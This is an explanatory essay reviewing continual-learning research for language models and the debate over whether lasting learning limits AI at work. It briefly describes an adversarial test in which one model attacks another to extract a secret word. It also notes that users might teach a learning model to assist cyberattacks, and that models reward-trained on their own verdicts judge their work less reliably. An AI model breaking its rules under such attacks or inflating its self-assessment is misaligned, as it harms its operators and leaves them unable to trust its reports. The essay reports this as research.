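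The models were small, and most of the facts were chosen to contradict their earlier training, which probably made them harder to learn than ordinary news. Even so, an accounts clerk could learn twenty facts in a morning.

### Changing only a few memory slots

If facts interfere because they share weights, one remedy is to give each fact weights that other facts rarely use. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, like an entry in the key-value cache, but these keys and values are weights that training can change. Each of the layer's four heads looks up only 32 slots per token.

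Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score, using a formula that search engines apply to words:

(share of the new fact's lookups) × log((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))

Here *N* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and *n* is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. Training changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores. Suppose *N* is 1,000. A slot with 10% of the new fact's lookups that is also used in every ordinary batch scores 0.10 × log(1) = 0, so training does not change it. A slot with only 4% of the lookups that is used in nine ordinary batches scores 0.04 × log(100.1), or about 0.18.

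The model learned the 1,000 trivia facts at least as well with this method as with LoRA or full training, and its score on the separate questions fell by only 11%. The percentages exaggerate the absolute differences, because a model this small (1.3 billion weights) could answer few of those questions before training. But the difference between 11% and 71% is still too large to dismiss.

Lin and colleagues built the memory layer into the model before its original training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to finished models and also reports little forgetting, so developers might not have to train a new model from scratch. A more serious limit is that both papers mainly test facts, which a system could look up in its notes anyway. Lin and colleagues want agents to get better at coding with experience, but they have not yet shown that a few hundred slots can store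 a skill as well as they store a fact.

### Training while reading

Dherin and colleagues showed that a context acts as if it had changed certain weights, and test-time training actually changes them. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes TTT-E2E, a model that can attend only to about the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens, it takes an ordinary training step on the text it has just processed. These steps change one layer in each block in the last quarter of the network. Each of those blocks also has a second layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in its original training.

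An ordinary model is a poor starting point for this because its developers chose its weights to work well without further changes. In a small trial, updating ordinary weights this way worked only slightly better than having no memory of earlier text. Tandon and colleagues instead simulate this process during the original training. The model updates itself on a text while they measure its errors, and they then adjust the starting weights so that future updates will help more. In the same trial, the resulting model did almost as well as one that could attend to the whole text.

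The result held in models with 3 billion weights. TTT-E2E predicted text at least as well as a model with full attention over contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it processed the text 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at remembering details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a number in a 128,000-token text, full attention found it 86% of the time and TTT-E2E 5% of the time. A model with the same short attention window and no weight updates also scored 5%, so the updates had not helped TTT-E2E find the number. They had stored something more like the gist of the text, which helps with predicting what comes next but not with recalling a specific number.

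In these experiments the model also starts each text from the same initial weights, so nothing learned from one text carries over to the next. A developer could keep the updated weights, but Tandon and colleagues prepared the starting weights for adapting to a single text, and it is unclear how well the model would work after months of updates on unrelated texts. Training such a model is 3.4 times slower than normal at the short context lengths where most training takes place. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model pick out the relevant passages first and trains only on those. This makes better use of the updates, but they still don't carry over to later texts.

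### An adapter in less than a second

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI in Tokyo use a second network, called a hypernetwork, to write an adapter without running any training steps when the adapter is made. The main model reads a document once, and the hypernetwork turns the model's internal activations into a rank-8 adapter. With the adapter attached, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in context.

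The hypernetwork learns to do this by distillation. For a document *c* and a question *x*, training reduces

KL( *p*(answer | *x*, *c*) ‖ *p*′(answer | *x*) )

which measures how far the answers of the model with the adapter, *p*′, differ from those of the original model with the document in front of it, *p*. Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about three million documents, so most of the work is done before a user's document arrives.

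On a standard reading test, a model with 2 billion weights and an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its context. Making the adapter took less than a second. Ordinary distillation on 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes per passage and did worse. On longer documents, the results were about 85% of the in-context score on one test and about 50% on two others.

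The adapter can also interfere with what the model already knows. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork the sentence "You are a useful assistant" in place of the passage, then asked the model the usual questions. Its score from its own knowledge fell from 0.20 to 0.10. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training was. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix the problem.

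Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Merger* that keeping a separate adapter for every document becomes unsustainable as documents keep arriving. They propose combining the hypernetwork's intermediate results into one adapter of fixed size. This works better than adding the finished adapters together, but the fixed size still limits how much the adapter can hold.

Doc-to-LoRA is also limited by its training target. The hypernetwork is trained to imitate the model with the document in its context, so its training doesn't reward a better understanding than the model gets from reading. If Byrnes is right that a model can't master linear algebra from textbooks in its context, an adapter that copied the model perfectly would copy its wrong answers too. Doc-to-LoRA is therefore a promising way to store what a model can already understand, but it doesn't yet let a model develop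 new understanding over weeks of study.

### Blocks that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, from researchers at Google, observes that a standard transformer has only two speeds. Its attention takes in every new token, while its other weights never change after training. The proposed design, Hope, replaces a fixed layer with a chain of blocks that update on different schedules. One block might take a training step every 512 tokens and another every few thousand. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while the slow blocks retain it longer. If a fast block loses something useful, a slower one may still have it and can pass it back.

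The researchers tested this by having models learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model using ordinary in-context learning did far worse this way than when it learned each language separately. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the in-context learning results for the separate languages, and versions with fewer levels did less well. This is good evidence that the range of speeds helps, at least over a sequence of two tasks.

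On tests of long documents, performance fell when the slowest block was updated more often, because the model then had no memory that stayed unchanged for long. Like TTT-E2E, Hope is also weak at recalling exact details. It found a long random identifier in a 16,000-token text 25% of the time, compared with 41% for a standard transformer. A version that kept full attention alongside the new blocks scored 42%.

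*Nested Learning* says that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" and describes it as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size has to lose some things to make room for others. People forget too, so a continual learner doesn't have to remember everything, but it does have to keep the right things. A fixed schedule doesn't distinguish a passing remark from a permanent change in the tax rules.

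### Why developers still ship frozen models

The main tests of these four methods used models with at most 8 billion weights, so the methods may be too new for a leading product. Some reasons to keep weights frozen would also remain even with a better training method.

Cost is the most obvious problem, though storage is less expensive than it may seem. A model with 4 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 8 gigabytes, so separate copies for a million users would need 8 million gigabytes. If the model consisted of matrices like the one described earlier, rank-8 adapters would reduce this to about 31,000 gigabytes, which is affordable. Computing the updates is harder. In the Doc-to-LoRA experiments, ordinary distillation of a single passage took minutes and more than 40 gigabytes of extra graphics memory. The hypernetwork avoids having to distill each document this way, but it took five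 days to train on eight high-end processors, and every new model needs its own hypernetwork.

A provider could save money by training one shared model on everyone's corrections, but then different users' corrections would interfere with one another. Suppose one company tells the assistant that Brandt writes dates with the day first, while another deals with a different Brandt that puts the month first. The same weights would have to accommodate both, and the O'Neill results suggest that the later correction could displace the earlier one. The model might also reveal one company's prices to another. Tandon and colleagues note that a chatbot retrained every hour would still be the same for every user at any given moment, whereas each person's brain learns from that person's own life. Separate adapters would solve much of this, but then nothing the assistant learned from one customer could help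 the next.

The third obstacle is safety testing. Before releasing a model, developers check it for dangerous behaviour using benchmarks and red teams, people who try to make it misbehave. The results apply only to the weights that were tested. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that losing this safety approval is a greater burden on developers than the computing, because every update produces different weights and the checks have to start again.

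Developers need to repeat the checks even when the new knowledge is harmless. After O'Neill and colleagues used varied examples to teach their model twenty facts about imaginary metals and the like, its average score on an unrelated set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will still refuse to help with a cyberattack after a month of learning from users, some of whom may be trying to teach it to help.

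Liu and colleagues propose a partial solution. Companies often compress a model by rounding its weights to a small set of values. If the nearest allowed values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 is stored as 0.2. Their method moves each weight only within its interval, so rounding the updated model produces exactly the file that the developers approved. The update is stored as a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original model.

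Liu and colleagues taught six tasks in sequence to a model with 8 billion weights, mixing in earlier material each time. At the end, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But it learned less and less from new tasks. In one run, its score on a task it had just studied fell from 0.76 for the first task to 0.38 for the last. The intervals also filled up, so after every second task the researchers had to round the weights again, which changed about a third of the stored values and produced a new file to approve.

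Between those points, the model that people use changes while the approved file stays the same. Liu and colleagues accept that the original test results do not carry over to the updated model. Their method lets a developer withdraw a bad update completely, but someone still has to discover that it is bad.

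## Which works better in tests: context, written notes or weight updates?

Developers can add to a model's context or notes without changing the weights that passed their safety tests, so they would have little reason to update the weights if these methods worked as well. Four studies from 2026 compare the options on series of related tasks, and the best method depends on what the system has to learn.

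### How agents keep notes

Many agents have a memory file, a short text that the harness adds to the context at the start of every session. It holds what the agent nearly always needs, such as the language a company works in, and lists the locations of longer documents. The agent opens those documents only when a task needs them. An accounts assistant's memory file might contain one line about Brandt's date format, with the supplier's full history kept in a separate file.

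During a long task, the context can fill up. The simplest remedy is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages. In compaction, the model summarizes the conversation so far, and the harness replaces the older messages with the summary.

A retrieval system such as Mem0 extracts many small memories from the agent's work and stores them in a database. Before each step, it searches for the most relevant ones and adds, say, the top ten to the context, so the model can't use the eleventh, even if it would have helped.

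All of these methods lose information. A summary may record that the agent fixed a bug but omit two fixes that failed, so the agent tries them again next week. More is lost each time a summary is itself summarized. If each summary kept a random 95% of the useful details in the previous one, about 60% would be left after ten. Good notes are also hard to write, because the model has to identify what information a fresh copy of itself would lack.

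### Notes compared with the full record

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from the first half of 2026 on six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and predicting disease outbreaks. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more if it uses fewer, so remembering the layout helps. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

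A strong model could do well on such tasks without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system with its memory and again with a fresh start on every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.2 out of 1 without memory and 0.4 with it, its gain is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The table shows the average gain over the six tasks and the average cost of a run.

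| Method | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
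| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The notepad is a page of notes that the model rewrites as it works. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons and edits it after each problem. Both did worse than keeping everything, and ACE cost more than three times as much.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built to manage memory, which is a little too strong. Retrieval did as well as the full record with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are wide. Claude Code, a programming agent, had larger gains than any plain-context system on two of the six tasks, sales forecasting (65.1%) and the database (43.6%). Overall, though, no method gained much more than a quarter of what was available. On the epidemiology task, where experts had confirmed there was something to learn, the systems learned almost nothing and seemed to rely on chance correlations.

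The notes did have one advantage, in that Sonnet with a notepad carried over the most from one set of conditions to the next. GPT-5.4 with the full record carried over almost nothing. The researchers measured this by the gain on the first problem after each change in conditions, when an agent can use only what it brings with it. They measured gain on the following problems separately and found that the full record and Claude Code helped agents adapt faster once they had some experience of the new conditions.

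Agents often stuck to an early mistake even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Written notes can make this worse, because a guess written down during the third problem looks like a settled fact by the thirtieth.

### Memory within a single game

The record matters even in a task that takes a person twenty minutes. In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The score for a level is

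(actions a typical successful person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%, so the benchmark measures how much experience a model needs to learn unfamiliar rules. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best model in the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scored 0.5%.

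OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that the official test harness made its models look worse than they were. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up so that it can compare models fairly.

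OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize has since found the same effect on games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports results from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
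|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for the two November models come from the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to reach 100%. Claude's higher score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the set-up used, though it can't have been the standard one.

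The same weights produce both scores, so these models can clearly work out unfamiliar rules. Much of what they lose in the standard set-up is their own earlier thinking. Astra's notes were precise, but they were still a poor substitute for the full record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact shorthand that the model made up as it played, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

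More thinking did not make up for the loss. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up at its highest reasoning effort, but 96.7% with the adapter even with the effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's handling of the rest of the conversation probably matters too, but these scores do not separate the two effects. On the games that Astra solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter and took less than a third of the time.

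With the adapter and at the highest effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency. This result weakens the claim that language models always need far more experience than people, at least in a small world with simple rules and after extensive prior training.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a model retains what it learns, because no game requires anything learned in an earlier one and the model never has to return to a game a month later. The rules also stay the same throughout a game, and every game has a definite goal.

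### Context and weight updates on the same tasks

None of the systems in Continual Learning Bench changed its weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares context, weight updates and a combination of the two. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, attempted 109 tasks in four settings: fixing bugs in one software library, managing files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to a financial database. It worked through each setting's tasks in five different orders, learning only from its own attempts and the resulting feedback. Only its first round of attempts at each task counted towards its score, so a method had to help with later tasks, not just repeated ones.

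To test context, the harness put complete records of earlier attempts in the model's context window. To test weight updates, the researchers mainly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to train a small adapter. The model makes 16 attempts at a task, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. Suppose four attempts succeed and score 1, while twelve fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

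The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. The context columns use the best overall policy, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full.

| Setting | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Files and apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
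| Financial database | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| **Average** | **28.8%** | **37.0%** | **49.4%** | **51.6%** |

Context alone worked much better than weight updates alone. Adding weight updates to context raised the average by only 2.2 points, not much more than the margin of error, and made the results for files and apps slightly worse. The updates helped more when the context also contained failed attempts, raising the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improving results in all 20 combinations of setting and task order.

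The model's behaviour suggests why the two methods can work together. With earlier attempts in its context, it no longer had to look up how the apps worked or search the same code again. But it also checked its work less often, and on the database tasks it increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries. Adding GRPO brought much of the checking back, possibly because GRPO rewards results and attempts that include a check succeed more often. When the task was to split an electricity bill between housemates, the model with context alone looked over the payment requests after sending them in 6% of attempts and succeeded in 10 of 16. With both methods, it looked them over in 44% of attempts and succeeded in all 16.

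*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. It gave a similar small model, Qwen3-8B, rules such as never revealing a secret word. A second AI model then had up to three attempts per scenario to make it break them, adjusting its attacks as it went. Over 100 scenarios, the untrained model kept to its rules 27.2% of the time. Putting feedback from earlier attacks into its prompt reduced this to 24.1%. Three methods of updating the weights raised it to between 43.9% and 75.2%.

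The best of these methods, SDPO, is a form of self-distillation that trains the model to answer as it does with feedback or a successful example in its context. On scenarios the model had not yet seen, SDPO reached 61.2%, compared with 28.3% for feedback in the prompt. It also led to less forgetting, with performance on earlier scenarios later falling 4.2 points from its peak, compared with 8.9 points for feedback in the prompt.

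SDPO did badly in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, where it left the model slightly worse than no learning at all, at 27.1%. So the results don't show that one method is simply better than another. They differ partly because Fallah and colleagues tested context under less favourable conditions. Their prompt held at most 20,000 tokens, dropped the oldest feedback first, and never showed the model its own successful replies. It also filled up with the text of earlier attacks. The best policy in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study showed the model complete successes.

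The two studies also required different kinds of learning. An agent navigating a software library lacks information that earlier attempts can supply. The model under attack had already been given its rules and had to learn to follow them more reliably. Context is probably better for giving a model missing facts and procedures, while weight updates are better for changing what it tends to do. The database tasks fit this explanation, because the model had to develop a habit of checking, and weight updates alone did about as well as context.

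Methods like GRPO are also hard to use outside a laboratory because they need several attempts at the same task, and an assistant can't send a customer the same invoice 16 times to see which version works best. Fallah and colleagues allowed the model only one run through each scenario but used replay, which reuses each experience, for up to 50 updates. SDPO reached 75.2% with replay and 45.3% with almost none. Too much replay made one of the other methods collapse. Each update took five to ten seconds and ran while the model worked on the next scenario, so it added little time but required a second high-end processor.

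### New subjects, changed facts and weak trends

Even among weight updates, the best method depends on how the world is changing. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, using the same model, Qwen3-8B, in most tests. Two, ACE and GEPA, change only the text the model receives. GEPA rewrites the standing instructions, tests the new versions and keeps the best. Four retrain all the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, GRPO, SDPO and SDFT. SDFT is a kind of self-distillation that keeps the model close to its previous version. The other two compress information into small attachments or temporary weight changes.

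In the first test, the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. GEPA learned fastest and raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that improvement was gone after the biology stage. SDFT learned more steadily and was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects. The two compression methods learned little.

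Holding on to old knowledge became a disadvantage when facts changed. The researchers took four snapshots of Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that had not, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the right one. GEPA did best on changed facts but reached only 0.24, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT struggled to learn the changes because its training kept pulling the model back towards its old answers, and its score on unchanged facts halved from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the only weight-retraining method to improve on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones, but its average improvement was just 1.6 points out of 100.

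GEPA's new instructions made the model worse at using what it knew, as the mixed examples did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Deleting the instructions would restore the original model, though. None of the eight methods corrected outdated facts well, and an agent that could look up the current Wikipedia article would probably do better than all of them.

The ranking changed again when the task was to learn a slow trend hidden in noise. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse because many of these outcomes depend on luck and the training rewarded lucky guesses. ACE learned to fit past years but failed on future ones. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from around chance to about 62%. The test years also ended in 2020, so the last figures are based on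 very few years, and share prices in 2020 were unusual.

In the final test, which comes closest to office work, an agent had to complete chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40%. These gains can't be compared directly, because the smaller model learned from a stronger agent's successful runs while the larger one learned from its own. Neither method helped much with ten-step chains, where the fine-tuned model succeeded 6.7% of the time.

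The main comparisons between context and weight updates all used models with eight or nine billion parameters. Larger models might make better use of notes and would cost more to retrain, so context may have a larger advantage in leading systems than these results suggest.

### Could better notes be enough?

There is a good argument that notes will be enough for most jobs, even if nobody finds a reliable way to update weights during use. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and a typical task takes up half of it. That leaves 500,000 tokens for permanent notes. If the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the space lasts 50 days. By then, a new model may have a larger window and be better at shortening the notes it inherits. Many notes could also point to longer documents, and if that cut the total to 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last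 500 days.

On this view, the notes hold information specific to the job, while each new release improves the model's general ability. A new model can also use the existing notes immediately, whereas an adapter works only with the weights it was trained with.

Developers could train models to take better notes. A model would finish a task and write its notes, and a fresh copy would use them on a series of other tasks. Training would reward the copy's results, minus a small penalty for the length of the notes. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The notepad's poor results in Continual Learning Bench may therefore reflect how today's models take notes more than the limits of notes in general. Standard scores on ARC-AGI-3, which depend on the model's own notes, rose from 62.7% to 79% in about ten weeks, though the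 newer models may simply be better at the games.

However, the notepad fell behind the full record within a few dozen problems mainly because the notes left out important information or kept outdated information, and more space would not fix either fault. Better training might, but the results of Fallah and colleagues are a harder problem for the argument. Their model already had the rules in its context and still broke them, so it is not obvious what a better note would have added. An agent can similarly ignore an instruction it wrote in its own memory file, such as "always check the total before sending".

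The argument is also about months of work, and none of these studies ran that long. The agents in Continual Learning Bench worked through tens of problems at a time, and those in *CLaaS* worked through 100 scenarios, whereas a busy accounts clerk might handle 100 invoices in two days.

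## How much does the lack of lasting learning hold AI systems back at work?

Patel (2025) thinks employees are useful mostly because they get better at their jobs over months. In that essay, published in June, he describes spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast that tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. A new employee might start at the same level but would improve over a few months by learning what the audience likes and what the boss always cuts, while the model would stay at five.

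Patel accepts that a model may start out better than the average person. But he argues that people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. His editors became very good this way, without anyone designing a training programme for each part of their work.

### Teaching the saxophone by letter

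To show the limits of written instructions, Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When he fails too, the teacher improves the notes for a third student. However good the notes become, nobody learns to play. Patel says this is the only way users can teach a language model anything.

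The saxophone example slightly understates how useful notes are, because much of an office job, unlike playing the saxophone, consists of facts and preferences that people can put into words. A model also isn't a beginner at writing. The comparison works better for tasks that depend on taste, such as choosing which thirty seconds of an interview people will want to watch.

Patel also gives two examples from his own work. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he had rewritten several paragraphs himself. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about his style. After he told Claude Code to compact a conversation, it would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

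These are clear cases of missing memory. A programmer can prevent the second fairly easily by putting the reason in a comment next to the code, where the model will see it before changing anything. For the first, Patel could paste the rewritten paragraphs into the next session, which would probably recover some of what the model had learned.

### Two bets

Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel on his podcast to expect white-collar work to be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped. Patel later wrote that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case.

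Patel then made two forecasts, each with a date at which he would take an even bet. By 2028, AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing receipts across websites and emailing people for missing invoices. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand his channel as well as a human editor would.

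Only the second bet is about lasting learning. He had doubts about taxes because models had little training data for using a computer, and because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Models have quickly become better at using computers since then. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

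Suppose a longer job, such as a tax return, had ten steps as hard as the benchmark's tasks, and one failure spoiled the whole return. An agent with a 72.6% chance of getting each step right would then get about 4% of returns right (0.726¹⁰). Many real steps would be easier, and a good agent would catch some of its mistakes, so its success rate would depend heavily on how well it checks its work.

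### Why train each skill in advance?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that AI companies were paying a whole industry to build practice environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use before they start work.

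Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a skill once and share it with every copy of a model when the skill is using a browser or another common tool, but says that most jobs also need skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and the biologist's next small task would need another round of training.

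The difference comes from fixed costs. Suppose a round of training costs $10,000 to set up. That works out to one cent per person for a million spreadsheet users. For a lab with 200 slides to check, it is $50 per slide, and the biologist would do better to check them herself.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, though, because a company that expects models to learn on the job in five years can still make money in the meantime by training them to use Excel. Coding agents also reduce the work of local training, since an agent can write and run the training program, although the biologist would still have to label the slides. The spending is better evidence of what the companies believed. They apparently did not expect learning on the job to arrive soon enough to make this training unnecessary.

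Patel also rejected the explanation that firms are just slow to adopt new technology, arguing that an AI as capable as a person could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and that adopting it would be less risky than hiring a stranger.

### Patel's change of mind

In December 2025, Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. Some people had told him that AI companies only needed to build a superhuman AI researcher, which would then work out how machines can learn from experience. He found this very implausible because such a researcher would lack a child's basic learning abilities.

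By November 2026, Patel had come to accept much of this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does, because researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, so a model can make progress by trying many ideas without new theories. He cites METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI.

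In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He has changed his mind, however, about whether companies must give models these abilities before they can build much stronger AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, had made nearly the same argument in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. Kokotajlo put even odds on human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he expected AI to code better than people and so speed up the discovery of new algorithms.

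Some evidence counts against this shortcut. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which leading models had to discover a training method as good as SDPO, the form of self-distillation that did best in *CLaaS*. The models had never seen the SDPO paper. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempt achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. This is an early result about a single method, but it is relevant because SDPO is a way for a model to learn from its mistakes.

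### Would a fuller record be enough?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert used his newsletter, Interconnects, to reply to Patel's first essay. Lambert thinks it is a mistake to want models that learn the way people do. He compares this to building a better bird when the industry is trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the 737. He thinks the problem Patel describes lies in the system around the model. Hardly anyone has put everything relevant to their job into a form that a model can read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that all the writing in Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing model's context, though Lambert had never tried putting it there.

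Lambert expected models to handle such records better in 2026 and to adapt in a way that feels rapid in about 2027. He thought users would be unable to distinguish this from continual learning. He accepted that it might not produce what company leaders call superintelligence, since models would still have to learn work such as new biological research through training.

Full records beat notepads in Continual Learning Bench, but even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the available gain. An archive of published posts also lacks much of what a human editor would see, such as the drafts Lambert threw away and his reasons for rejecting them.

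Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2026 that continual learning may not be needed. The best support for this view comes from software, where agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to port about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust.

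However, porting code is close to ideal work for a system without lasting learning. The old program specifies what the new one must do, tests can check whether it does, and the system can read the finished files in later sessions. Patel had already made an exception for software engineering in June 2025, because so much of it is text. The port shows that some very large jobs don't require lasting learning, but it is weak evidence about whether video editing does.

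### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's June essay and agreed with much of it, including the claim that there would be no mass automation of office work without further progress. But he disagreed with Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is nothing like the deliberate way people learn. In his view, when an employee notices that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's feedback or from the result itself, the brain makes something like a reinforcement-learning update.

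An AI system could do the same, but Greenblatt thinks current ones are less reliable at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for a favourable verdict. He also thinks they learn less from each experience (they have lower sample efficiency). He considers both differences a matter of degree and says AI systems are improving in both areas.

Greenblatt also gives a reason to doubt that AI will soon learn as efficiently as people. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If an AI learned as much as a person from the same amount of computing, a single run of that size would make it vastly superhuman. He thinks companies will make up for poor efficiency with far more data and practice, and will probably automate AI research before any system learns on the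 job as efficiently as the best people.

Greenblatt guessed that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problem, and that companies had not turned it into an easy product. He thought something other than learning limited AI systems on most useful tasks. Coding agents in mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours, and they usually failed because they got confused or managed the task badly, so remembering the previous month would not have helped them much.

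### What goes wrong in an office

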